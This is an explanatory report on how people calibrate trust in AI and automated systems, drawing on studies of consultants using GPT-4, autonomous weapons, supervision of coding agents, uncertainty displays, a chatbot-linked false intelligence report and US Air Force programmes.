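### Consultants on both sides of the frontier

Professional experience doesn't necessarily help people guess where a model will fail. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The results first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026).

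*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026) compared consultants working with and without GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited GPT-4 well, all part of developing and launching a product, those who used it completed 12.2 per cent more tasks, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced better work. The researchers chose another task, a business case, because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. To solve it, consultants had to combine figures in a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Of those without AI, 84.5 per cent got it right, compared with 60.0 and 70.6 per cent in the two groups that had GPT-4. On average, using GPT-4 reduced the share of correct answers by nearly a quarter.

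Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of a model's abilities a "jagged frontier" because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. They report that consultants tended to rely too much on the AI. These were specialists doing familiar work, and most could have solved the case themselves, so they knew enough to reject a wrong answer. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or used it to avoid the work of comparing the sources.

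Because the researchers chose the case so that GPT-4 would fail, the experiment doesn't show how often consultants would encounter such a task. If nearly all their work resembled the other 18 tasks, they could gain overall from relying on GPT-4 even though it sometimes misled them. They would gain more if they could tell which tasks to do themselves.

Models have improved a lot since 2023, and a current one may now handle the case correctly. This creates another problem for users, because a record of successes and failures applies only to the version that produced it. Someone who learned in 2023 that chatbots were bad at arithmetic may still be doing sums by hand that a current model would get right. Similarly, a prompt that worked well on last year's model isn't guaranteed to work on this year's.

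### Whether soldiers can trust a weapon that makes its own plans

Some systems give open-ended answers and also have the authority to take open-ended actions. A weapon ordered to clear a building might choose its own route, decide whom to treat as hostile, and change its plan when it finds a locked door. Roff and Danks argue in *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System* and a related 2018 article that soldiers currently have no way to develop the trust that such weapons require. The weapons they discuss, which they considered a near-future technology, select and attack targets without human intervention, respond to changes in the situation, and make plans that extend beyond the immediate goal.

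One argument starts from a distinction between thin and thick trust. Thin trust requires people to know what something will do. It is enough for a rifle or a truck, which only has to be predictable and reliable in known conditions. Thick trust requires people to know why someone acts as they do, including their values, beliefs and dispositions. If a soldier knows that her sergeant would never abandon the wounded, she can rely on him in a situation neither of them has trained for.

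Roff and Danks claim that soldiers need thick trust in one another, because battlefields change rapidly and no training can cover every situation. Armies use drill to make soldiers more predictable to each other, but drill has the same limit.

The central premise is that autonomous weapons are not predictable enough for thin trust. Such a weapon can do something new even in familiar conditions, and it is deployed precisely because it can adapt to unfamiliar ones. Soldiers would therefore need thick trust in it. In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks explains that it is very hard to know whether a system will do the right thing in a surprising situation without understanding what it prioritises.

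The final premise is that armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons in ways that don't let soldiers learn these priorities. A soldier may live with her comrades for months, but receive a new weapon with a manual and a short course. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy will lead to less trust, at least in the near future.

They suggest three remedies, which could work together. Armed forces could train a specialist handler for each weapon, as they do for military animals. They could have the weapon train with its whole unit, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. They could also change how they develop and buy weapons so that everyone involved understands what the weapon is and how to use it.

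One objection is that commanders can make an autonomous weapon predictable by limiting its use. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that unpredictability will affect how, when and where armed forces may use these weapons, but that it does not justify a blanket conclusion about them. Suppose a navy releases an autonomous torpedo for two hours in a closed stretch of water that contains only enemy submarines. The commander can predict that the torpedo won't hit a ferry, which is what she most needs to know, even though nobody can predict its route.

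McFarland (2022), in *Reconciling Trust and Control in the Regulation of Autonomous Military Systems*, observes that governments discussing rules for autonomous weapons have focused on people's ability to keep a system's behaviour within tight limits, and have hardly discussed trusting the system to behave as intended.

Danks accepts part of this objection. He wants a person to examine the weapon and its surroundings before each mission and decide whether to proceed, since the weapon may be impossible to recall later. But he warns that AI systems can be highly reliable in particular contexts without being good at recognising which context they are in. For example, the torpedo may attack a ferry that strays into the closed water. Limits make thin trust reasonable only while someone can keep the conditions fixed, and armed forces want autonomous weapons partly for places where nobody can. The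 objection therefore refutes a general claim that soldiers can't trust such weapons, but it is much weaker for long missions in uncontrolled areas.

A different reply is that testers can discover a weapon's dispositions by putting it through hundreds of exercises in which destroying a target would endanger a bystander, and recording what it does. Roff and Danks's proposal for joint training assumes that soldiers can learn something this way.

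Here again, it is difficult to generalise from known cases. A soldier can infer a lot about a comrade from a few choices because people share many motives, but she has no such basis for understanding a machine. A weapon that spared the bystander in 200 exercises may have been responding to the bright vest the bystander wore each time. A software update could also change the weapon's behaviour overnight.

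Continued testing could catch some of these changes. *Principles into Practice*, a British guide to the ethics of military AI, cites a UK rule, JSP 936, that requires continuous assessment of AI systems throughout their lives. This suggests procurement is becoming less of an obstacle than Roff and Danks described. But testing will help soldiers only if they learn the results, and the Patriot crews of 2003 never learned what earlier tests had found.

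It may also be a mistake to look for values in a machine. Roff and Danks acknowledge that autonomous weapons don't have human beliefs, desires or reasons, and that the concepts people use to explain each other's actions may not apply to them. A defender of thick trust could settle for knowing the weapon's priorities. If engineers program a weapon to break off an attack whenever it calculates more than a 1 per cent chance of harming a civilian, soldiers can use that fact whether or not the weapon has values.

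This works for an explicit rule, but a system that has learned its behaviour from data may not follow any rule simple or stable enough for soldiers to learn. In that case, the weapon's lack of values supports Roff and Danks's pessimism. Soldiers could not have thick trust in the weapon because it would have no priorities for them to know, and they could not have thin trust because it would still be unpredictable.

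### Why nobody can test every plan

*Certifiable Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lyons, Clark and colleagues, 2017) considers the same problem from the point of view of officials who certify systems as safe. Aviation safety rules imply that critical software must always produce the same output from the same input. Testers usually check each component separately and leave interactions between components for later tests of the whole system. Officials then rely on a human pilot to deal with any risks the tests missed.

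Systems that take initiative don't fit this procedure, because they respond to situations their designers didn't anticipate, which testers therefore can't list. They are also most useful in uncertain conditions, where the number of possible situations is largest. A person working with such a system may be unable to take over its workload if it fails, so she is a poor safeguard against whatever the testers missed.

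Even a small planning problem has too many possible plans to test them all. If a plan has 20 steps with three options at each, there are about 3.5 billion possible plans. Testing them all at one per second would take 110 years and would cover only one starting situation.

Lyons and colleagues propose adding transparency and scenario-based training to the existing checks. Transparency means telling people about the system's goals, its awareness of its surroundings, the limits of its task and the analysis behind its choices. People then work with the system in various scenarios and see whether it keeps to the principles its designers programmed into it.

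The proposal's description of the system's goals helps people predict what it will do in situations they have not seen, and the scenarios let them check whether that description is accurate. Together, these give people knowledge that resembles what Roff and Danks require for thick trust, but people don't have to assume that the machine has a character.

Test scenarios are only a sample of the situations a system may face. If a system completes 50 of them without violating a principle, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would violate one in fewer than about 6 per cent of such situations. That figure applies only if real missions resemble the scenarios, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create situations that don't. Testers can learn more from 50 scenarios that differ from one another than from 50 variations on the same one, though they still have to judge which differences will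 matter to the system.

### How people supervise coding agents

Coding agents provide evidence about how people supervise open-ended systems at work. These agents use a language model to write programs, edit files and run commands, often over many steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use the company's own agent, Claude Code. At the time, users had to approve each action by default, but they could choose to let the agent act without approval.

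As people gained experience with Claude Code, they approved fewer actions individually but interrupted it more often, with interruptions in 5 per cent of turns among new users and about 9 per cent among experienced ones. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that in the longest sessions, users let the agent work for more than 40 minutes.

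Anthropic interprets the gradual change as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may have been adjusting the default setting to their preference. Growing trust would not necessarily be misplaced. A user who approves actions one at a time may not notice that the work as a whole is going in the wrong direction. Someone who lets the agent run and watches its progress may be better placed to notice this and stop it. The rise in interruptions fits that explanation, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks.

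Long-term users also differ from new ones. People who got poor results from the agent have probably stopped using it, so those who remain are more likely to have work it does well. They could have good reason to check it less than new users do.

Anthropic concluded that people give its models less freedom than the models can handle. If so, users trust the models too little on average, but they could still trust them too much with a few dangerous commands. Similarly, an operator whose trust in an aid is well calibrated on average can still rely on it for the wrong images.

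Later data suggest that having users approve each action provides little protection. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. This rate alone does not show that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.9 per cent.

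A better test is to insert a command that a careful user should refuse. In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

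Vigilance research would predict that decline in people watching for a rare event. The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support a change to its product, which now uses an automated check in place of most individual approvals. But ordinary users have many requests to review. They spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to another Anthropic study.

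If people miss most dangerous commands, they lose less protection than they might expect when they stop approving each one. In 1,000 sessions like those in the test, individual approval would have stopped about 136 dangerous commands. Losing that protection still matters for users who have no other safeguard, because interrupting an agent after it has deleted a database does not restore the data.

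Users examine plans more critically than commands. They approve nearly every command, but when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39 per cent of the time. Users can tell from a plan whether the agent has understood what they want, even if they don't know the details of every command. Many of these rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than mistakes in the plan, but they still show that users do not approve everything the agent proposes. Asking for approval less often, at points where users have something to contribute, may therefore produce better supervision than asking at every step.

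### How much detail to give about uncertainty

Readers of a long answer also have to choose what to check, since one claim can be false when many others are true. A single confidence figure for the whole answer won't help them find the false one. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed displays would make people more careful in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*.

In one study, 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions after seeing a language model's answers, four right and four wrong. They could follow links or search the web before answering. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the other three groups each saw a different display of it.

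| Level of detail | What people saw | Effect compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | A bar showing the model's stated uncertainty | Less confidence in their own answers, but no more agreement with the model |
| Reasoning steps | A diagram with a figure for each argument for or against the answer | Less confidence in their own answers and less outside checking, but no more agreement |
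| Individual words | Red shading, darker for less certain words | More agreement with the model |

More detail therefore did not make people more careful. None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate either, perhaps because the questions were so hard.

The word display shows why a detailed figure can mislead. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each one. For each word, Villavicencio and colleagues calculated

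uncertainty = 1 − e^L

where L is the average logarithm of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a word consists of two tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. The formula gives an uncertainty of 0.4. This measures how sure the model was of its wording, which is different from how likely the claim is to be true. A model may hesitate between "tablet" and "pill", which doesn't matter, and then state the wrong dose with no hesitation at all. Readers who take the unshaded words as safe would accept the dose.

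People may also have checked less with the diagram of reasoning steps because examining each argument and its figure made them feel that they had already checked the answer. But the same model produced both the arguments and the figures, so examining them was no substitute for consulting an independent source.

The three displays also differed in more than detail. The figures for words came from the model's token probabilities, while those for whole answers and reasoning steps came from asking the model how uncertain it was. One display was a bar, one a diagram and one coloured text. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by pointing out that real systems use different methods at each level. Their results are therefore a fair comparison of three practical designs, but they can't show that the amount of detail alone caused the differences.

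The wording of a warning can matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier finding that people relied less on wrong answers that began with "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement of uncertainty worked less well.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four people familiar with it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes these sources as anonymous.

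Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises what sources told CNN. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft were already in the air, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source called the report "entirely false" and said the episode "almost started a war".

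CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026) in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions. The published accounts do not include the analyst's prompts or the chatbot's answer, so it is unclear whether the chatbot invented the nuclear components or misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest, such as a part with both civilian and military uses.

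The reported evidence doesn't establish that the incident was a case of automation bias, although Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls it an apparent textbook example. The term applies only if the analyst overlooked contrary evidence, and nobody has reported what other evidence the analyst had. The analyst may have trusted the chatbot too much, or may have had doubts but no time to resolve them.

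For the people who received the report, by contrast, its familiar format apparently made the chatbot's conclusion look like conventional intelligence, and they may not have known that AI was involved. If so, they were trusting the format and the command that issued the report, whatever they thought of chatbots. Readers normally take a standard format as a sign that an analyst has gone through the usual steps. A system with open-ended outputs can produce the format without those steps, but an aid that only labelled cargo could not.

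Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while giving "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from". If the report had included a record of where its data came from, readers might have seen that the claim about nuclear components came from a chatbot.

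Human oversight worked in this case, though only after the aircraft had taken off, because officials went back to the underlying intelligence instead of judging the report by its appearance. According to Schuler's summary, different parts of the US military and intelligence community use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying what AI produces.

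## How armed forces and industry build and test trust

An organisation trying to build trust in an automated system may want people to use the system more, or to use it only where it is good enough. These aims can call for different programmes.

Suppose an aid answers yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of every 100 right. Its users accept 70 per cent of its right answers and 30 per cent of its wrong ones. A publicity campaign would raise both rates by 20 percentage points. A training course would teach users to recognise weak answers, so they would accept 90 per cent of the aid's right answers and 10 per cent of its wrong ones.

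| Out of 100 answers | Accepted | Accepted although wrong | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 62 | 6 | 70 |
| After the campaign | 82 | 10 | 82 |
| After the course | 74 | 2 | 90 |

The campaign improves decisions because the aid is usually right, but users also accept more of its wrong answers. A manager who counted only how often people used the aid would prefer the campaign to the course.

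### Which aim organisations state

Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, advise military testers to aim for calibrated trust and warn that systems built to "maximize trust" will produce overtrust. They also quote Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2021 that operators "must come to trust the outputs of AI systems". She did not add in that sentence that the outputs must deserve trust, although she made a responsible approach to AI the foundation of that trust.

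Military officials call for trust in machines but also warn against too much of it. In a panel discussion transcribed in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force called for "high trust human machine teams". Shannon Pallone, who manages command systems for the Space Force, rejected "blind trust" in machines. A poster in the Pentagon reads "I want YOU to use AI". Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, calls this drive to increase use a success because GenAI.mil, the military's chatbot service, reached 1.5 million users. That figure measures use, and it would be just as high if many of those people were accepting wrong answers.

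Companies have a commercial reason to want more trust. On the same panel, Jonathan Hudgins of Google attributed trust to products that "deliver extraordinary value" and to thorough testing. Razin and Alexander argue that vendors gain from maximising trust, and give the carmaker Tesla as an example. In a 2022 survey, Tesla was the company people most trusted to develop safe self-driving cars, while its vehicles accounted for 91 per cent of crashes linked to self-driving features. Those figures are weak evidence of overtrust, because crash counts depend on how many cars have such features and how thoroughly each maker reports crashes. They also don't show what the drivers believed.

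### Telling users how reliable an aid is

The cheapest method is to give users the aid's error rate. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested this method with an aid that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. Like the aircraft aid, it challenges a target by radio and displays "unknown" if no transponder answers. An unknown target may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, so soldiers need to know how often unknown targets are enemies.

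Twenty-four people completed a simulated shooting task with and without the aid, whose reliability varied. The researchers told half of them how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how far the aid changed a participant's general readiness to shoot. Participants who were told the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to it more appropriately.

The results also suggest that knowing the figure is only part of the process. Participants' trust in the aid was related to how reliable they believed it was and to how much they relied on it, but those two were not directly related to each other. With only 12 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate link between them.

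In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) studied 60 command teams, each with one person and two software agents. Operators' knowledge of the agents' reliability affected how well they corrected bad recommendations. Experienced operators accepted fewer bad recommendations than inexperienced ones. Telling people the error rate therefore seems to help, though they also need enough skill to act on it.

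A published figure can become wrong when conditions change, even if the equipment stays the same. Suppose 10 per cent of friendly transponders are broken and no enemy carries a transponder. If a patrol meets 60 enemies and 140 friends, the aid labels 74 people "unknown", and 81 per cent of them are enemies. If a patrol meets ten enemies and 190 friends, it labels 29 people "unknown", and only 34 per cent of them are enemies. A soldier who learned the first figure in training and applied it on the second patrol would be far too ready to shoot.

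### Showing confidence case by case

A display that shows the system's confidence in each answer could warn users about such changes. In an experiment John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter published in 2006, instructor pilots flew a simulator with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. The right response depends on where the ice has formed, and the wrong one can make the aircraft stall. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others also saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The pilots who saw these changes stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

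In *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, Price (2012) tested confidence displays in a consumer task. An aid recommended prescription drug plans, and participants could agree, disagree or look at the underlying data. Price first compared how much attention different displays demanded, including numbers, bars, colours and facial expressions. In the main experiment, the type of display had no effect on trust, and people who saw a confidence display did no better than people who saw none.

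Price's distinction between two kinds of task may explain the difference. In some tasks, people perform badly because they lack information, as when a pilot cannot see the ice on the tail, and another reading can help. In others, they already have more information than they can process, so another reading only adds to the load. A shopper comparing many plans on many features may have this problem. Price's participants also received feedback after every choice, which could have taught them how good the aid was without any display.

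Price concluded that designers should test a confidence display against no display before they pay for one. This is good advice for military systems too, because accurate confidence figures are hard to produce. A classifier that was not trained on a new type of drone may label it a bird with high confidence.

### Explanations in a factory and a fashion company

An explanation can help users judge a particular answer if it directs them to something they can check. Julian Senoner and colleagues tested this in a 2024 paper, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. Workers in an electronics factory made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. All of them had help from an AI system that scored images of the products, and some also saw a heatmap, a coloured layer marking the parts of each image that most affected its score.

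The heatmap raised accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, averaged over faulty and sound products. In a second experiment, in which radiologists made 5,650 judgements of chest X-rays, heatmaps raised accuracy by 4.7 points. A heatmap makes the system's output quick to check. If it highlights a solder joint, the inspector looks at the joint, and if it highlights a shadow on the background, she can overrule the system. The researchers measured the accuracy of final decisions, so a general rise in trust would not by itself have produced a good score.

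Timothy DeStefano and colleagues found the opposite in a field experiment at a fashion retailer. Employees decided how many of each product to send to each shop, with a recommendation from one of two algorithms. They could follow the reasoning of only one of the algorithms. They accepted the opaque algorithm's advice more often, and their decisions were better as a result, particularly when sales were uncertain.

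Interviews and observation suggested two reasons. Employees who could follow the simpler algorithm's reasoning thought they could see its mistakes and overrode advice they should have accepted. They couldn't correct the opaque algorithm this way, but they knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. Because the experiment compared two different algorithms, differences in their advice may explain part of the result.

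The two findings are compatible because a factory inspector can compare the highlighted spot with the product in front of her, while a retail employee who sees that a forecast uses recent sales cannot check next week's demand. She can only compare the forecast with her own theory of what customers want, and understanding the algorithm makes her more confident in that theory. The retailer also benefited from employees' deference only because the opaque algorithm was good, since colleagues' endorsement would have persuaded them to follow a poor one just as well.

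Razin and Alexander warn of a third possibility, that users never examine the explanation. They cite research suggesting that people often form a general impression of a system, and that even an inaccurate explanation can reassure them just by being there. They also argue that greater openness should not always increase trust, because users who see a poor system clearly ought to trust it less. They would give testers and operators different explanations. A tester may need the details of the algorithm, while an operator mainly needs to know what the system is for and when it will work.

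### Training that includes failures

Letting trainees see a system fail has more effect than warning them that it can. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey showed this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. During training, one group saw the aid make mistakes, while the other only heard that it might. The researchers then recorded how much information each person checked before accepting a diagnosis.

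People who had seen failures during training checked more, but they did not check everything they needed to. The researchers concluded that this training reduces the risk of complacency without removing it. Some people who checked too little still did not follow the aid's false advice.

Instructors have to put rare failures into training deliberately. If an aid fails once in 1,000 cases, a trainee who practises on 50 ordinary cases has only a 5 per cent chance of seeing a failure. If an instructor adds five failures, the trainee sees an aid that is wrong about once in ten cases, and she may leave the course ready to reject good advice. Instructors can reduce this risk by telling trainees the true failure rate and explaining that the added failures are there so they can practise recognising them.

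A debriefing can show trainees why a failure happened. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, said on the AFA panel that pilots review simulated missions flown with uncrewed aircraft. They see the software's commands and the inputs behind them, then discuss whether to accept the behaviour or ask for changes. He acknowledged that the record does not explain everything, but a pilot who learns that an aircraft turned away because it misjudged a radar return knows which other situations to watch for.

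### Widening permissions in steps

Many organisations give an automated system a small task first and extend its authority as it succeeds. Cropsey recommends this in Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* because operators can then compare the system's inputs with its outputs. With narrow uses, he argued, people "still have a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like. His reason applies only while operators can do the task themselves, so the method gives less protection as the system moves on to work that people can't check.

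The Air Force is testing its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, in stages. According to Helfrich, the developers ran the software thousands of times in simulation, then flew it in real aircraft. Next, a unit of operators was to try it out, and after that the jets were to join large exercises. In combat, a pilot would choose among tactics for up to four of the jets, which would fly themselves. Helfrich described human control of the decision to use lethal force as a "red line".

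His team also separates two kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft in the air and follows a route. Mission autonomy chooses tactics, within limits that the flight software enforces. Engineers can therefore change the tactics without repeating every flight-safety check. Helfrich wants to make such changes overnight or even between flights.

Fast updates make trust harder to build, because a record of good missions applies only to the software version that flew them. After an update to the tactical software, the flight software still sets the same limits, so a pilot has reason to expect that the jet won't crash, but less reason to expect it to choose the same tactic. A sensible procedure would be to tell the pilot what had changed and repeat the exercises that the change could affect.

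Developers can also take automation away. Pallone described a system that gave battle managers automated advice they couldn't explain to their superiors. Her team removed the automation, let the managers gain experience, and planned to restore it once they understood how it reached its answers. A programme that sought only adoption would have kept the automation, so removing it is evidence that an organisation is willing to reduce use.

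Hudgins gave the robotaxi company Waymo as a civilian example. Waymo expands one area at a time and begins in each city with a person in the driver's seat. It also gets a lot of feedback, because its cars drive the same streets every day. Other road users behave unpredictably, but few study the cars for weaknesses to exploit, as an enemy would.

No experiment has compared these programmes with a faster introduction of the same systems, so the case for introducing systems in steps rests mainly on reasoning. One danger is that the early steps are usually the easiest. Razin and Alexander believe that confidence from Patriot's earlier successes contributed to the mistakes of 2003. Each new permission therefore requires testing the system on the new task, however well it performed the previous one.

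### How researchers measure trust in flight

In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched its Air Combat Evolution programme with the stated aim of increasing trust in combat autonomy. The programme used dogfights, in which fighter aircraft manoeuvre against each other at close range, as a test problem. DARPA planned for AI to fly the aircraft while the pilot managed a wider battle.

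Researchers measured pilots' trust during flights in a two-seat jet trainer run by the University of Iowa. A safety pilot in the front seat carried out manoeuvres generated by an algorithm, so the pilot in the back had the impression that the AI was flying. While the pilot in the back worked on a battle-management task, sensors recorded that pilot's physical responses and gaze direction. A pilot who kept looking outside to see what the aircraft was doing presumably trusted it less than one who concentrated on the task.

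Gaze has an advantage over a questionnaire because it shows what a pilot does while the risk is present. But a glance outside could come from curiosity or trained habit rather than distrust, and a pilot who never looks up may trust the system too much. To measure calibration, the researchers would need to compare how often pilots look up when the AI is flying well and when it is flying badly. Well-calibrated pilots would look up more often when it is flying badly.

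The programme produced clearer results about the AI's performance than about pilots' trust in it. In 2020, an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In September 2023, AI flew a modified F-16, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were on board but did not need to take over. In announcing these flights, DARPA did not report how closely pilots' trust had followed the AI's performance. The agency had, however, shown that researchers could record trust-related behaviour in a real cockpit.

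In July 2026, the Air Force moved this work to more aircraft. Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, reported that pilots had begun flying F-16s modified so that AI agents can control them. With a pilot on board, the Air Force can test the software in realistic conditions while someone can still intervene. Researchers can also record when pilots intervene and whether they needed to.

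Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation with the Defense Department in 2023. The centre develops ways to assess whether systems are trustworthy and whether people's trust matches what those systems can do. Its work includes guidance on developing and testing autonomous weapons. Such guidance can improve tests, but it is not evidence that operators' trust in the resulting systems is better calibrated.

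This work responds to a finding by Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, that few US military research programmes on AI directly studied trust between people and machines. Most instead tried to build trust into the system through features such as reliability and explainability. Konaev and colleagues considered these features necessary but insufficient, since people's attitudes also depend on their experience and on the organisation around them.

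A complete field test would therefore measure the system and its users together. Testers would record how often the system was right, how often operators accepted its advice when it was right, and how often they accepted it when it was wrong. Comparing the last two figures would show whether operators had become better at judging the advice or just more willing to accept it. Testers would repeat the test after major updates because, as Razin and Alexander note, trustworthiness changes with the task and the surroundings.

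### Frequent feedback and rare emergencies

Factories can measure an automated aid's error rate much faster than armed forces can. An organisation needs about 70 checked cases to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the rate has doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, if it accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A factory that rechecks 200 products per shift can collect that many in a few hours. Patriot units fired on 11 occasions in the main phase of the 2003 Iraq war, so they would have needed more than six such campaigns to collect as many.

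| | Factory or shop | Combat or plant emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Hundreds or thousands a day | A few, perhaps years apart |
| How people learn the outcome | Later inspection, returns or sales | Investigation, sometimes with no clear answer |
| What practice on ordinary cases teaches | Most of what users need | Little about the case that matters most |
| Main substitute for experience | Usually unnecessary | Simulation and exercises |

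Civilian organisations have better opportunities for feedback because their cases are frequent, but they need to check those cases, including a sample of the decisions that looked correct. A factory that retests only the products its inspectors reject will find false alarms but not the defective products they missed, which customers may return months later. A retailer whose shop sells out of a coat by noon knows that it sent too few, but not how many more it could have sold.

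Remote ship operation is a civilian job that is uneventful nearly all the time, but the exceptions can be disastrous. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies of ships that run with little or no crew. In remote control, an operator on shore steers the ship. In remote supervision, the ship steers itself and the operator steps in when necessary, sometimes only after the system sends a request for help.

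Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in emergencies and in handovers, when control passes between the ship and the shore. A handover often happens because the situation has become too difficult for the software. The operator then has to understand it quickly after a long period of watching. If two ships approach head-on at 12 knots each, the gap between them closes by about 740 metres a minute, or more than two kilometres in the three minutes an operator might need to work out what is happening.

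Supporters of autonomous ships often note that human error causes most collisions at sea; estimates in the review range from 89 to 96 per cent. Automation could prevent many of those errors, but it also creates new ones in the control room. A supervisor who oversees hundreds of uneventful crossings without a handover learns almost nothing from them about how well she and the system will manage an emergency together.

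The review recommends training operators in detailed simulators, some with the ship's real control hardware. It also proposes displays that adapt to the operator's state, giving more explanation when she needs to understand a decision and less when she is overloaded. These displays are a plausible response to the handover problem, but the design is based on earlier research and still needs a trial that compares operators' performance with and without it.

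Simulation has the same limitations for ships and fighter jets. Designers can include only the failures they have thought of, and trainees know that nobody is in danger. But operators can face more emergencies in one week of simulation than they would otherwise see in a career, and they learn the correct answer after each one.

### What the US Air Force said in 2026

In its AI strategy, the US Department of the Air Force (2026) called for wider use of AI and an "AI-first" culture. It told the board that oversees AI to move from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal", and it wants testers to produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision" and avoid exhaustive checklists that delay deployment.

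The same strategy contains some elements of trust calibration. Testing is to continue after a system enters service, and the degree of assurance is to depend on the mission's risk. The department also plans AI training for all personnel, including how to monitor and evaluate AI applications. The document calls for speed throughout but sets no target for how well people should recognise a system's errors.

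*Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported in September that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents would require new doctrine, training and permissions. A commander may use new permissions to expand an agent's authority or to limit it. Comfort alone is a poor goal, because an airman can be comfortable with an agent that is about to make a mistake.

Former and current officials agree that practice is important. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, said in July that people must "accumulate a basis for trust over time" through simulations and exercises (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen* describes a similar programme of "deliberate trust-building", in which planning and debriefing tools are part of the weapon system.

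The most specific public evidence is Helfrich's account of a tablet that pilots use to direct the uncrewed jets. At first, pilots wanted to see almost everything the jets were doing. After practicing in simulation, they asked for less, and experienced users told newcomers that they would not need the extra information. When pilots later used the tablet while flying an F-22, the system behaved as it had in the simulator, and Helfrich reported that this increased their trust.

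The pilots may have wanted less information because their trust was well founded, as they had watched the software many times and could still request the details. They may also have become complacent, since people who have stopped checking a system also want less information about it. The newcomers had not yet seen the evidence that persuaded their colleagues. An evaluator could help show which explanation is right by making one jet behave wrongly in the simulator and recording how soon pilots noticed with the full display and with the reduced one.

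Other announcements describe activity more than results. In June, AFMC, the Air Force's materiel command, publicised a two-week experiment in Las Vegas on teams of people and machines, aimed at faster decisions. But a team can also become faster by checking less. A test of trust would need to report how often the teams rejected bad advice as well as how quickly they acted.

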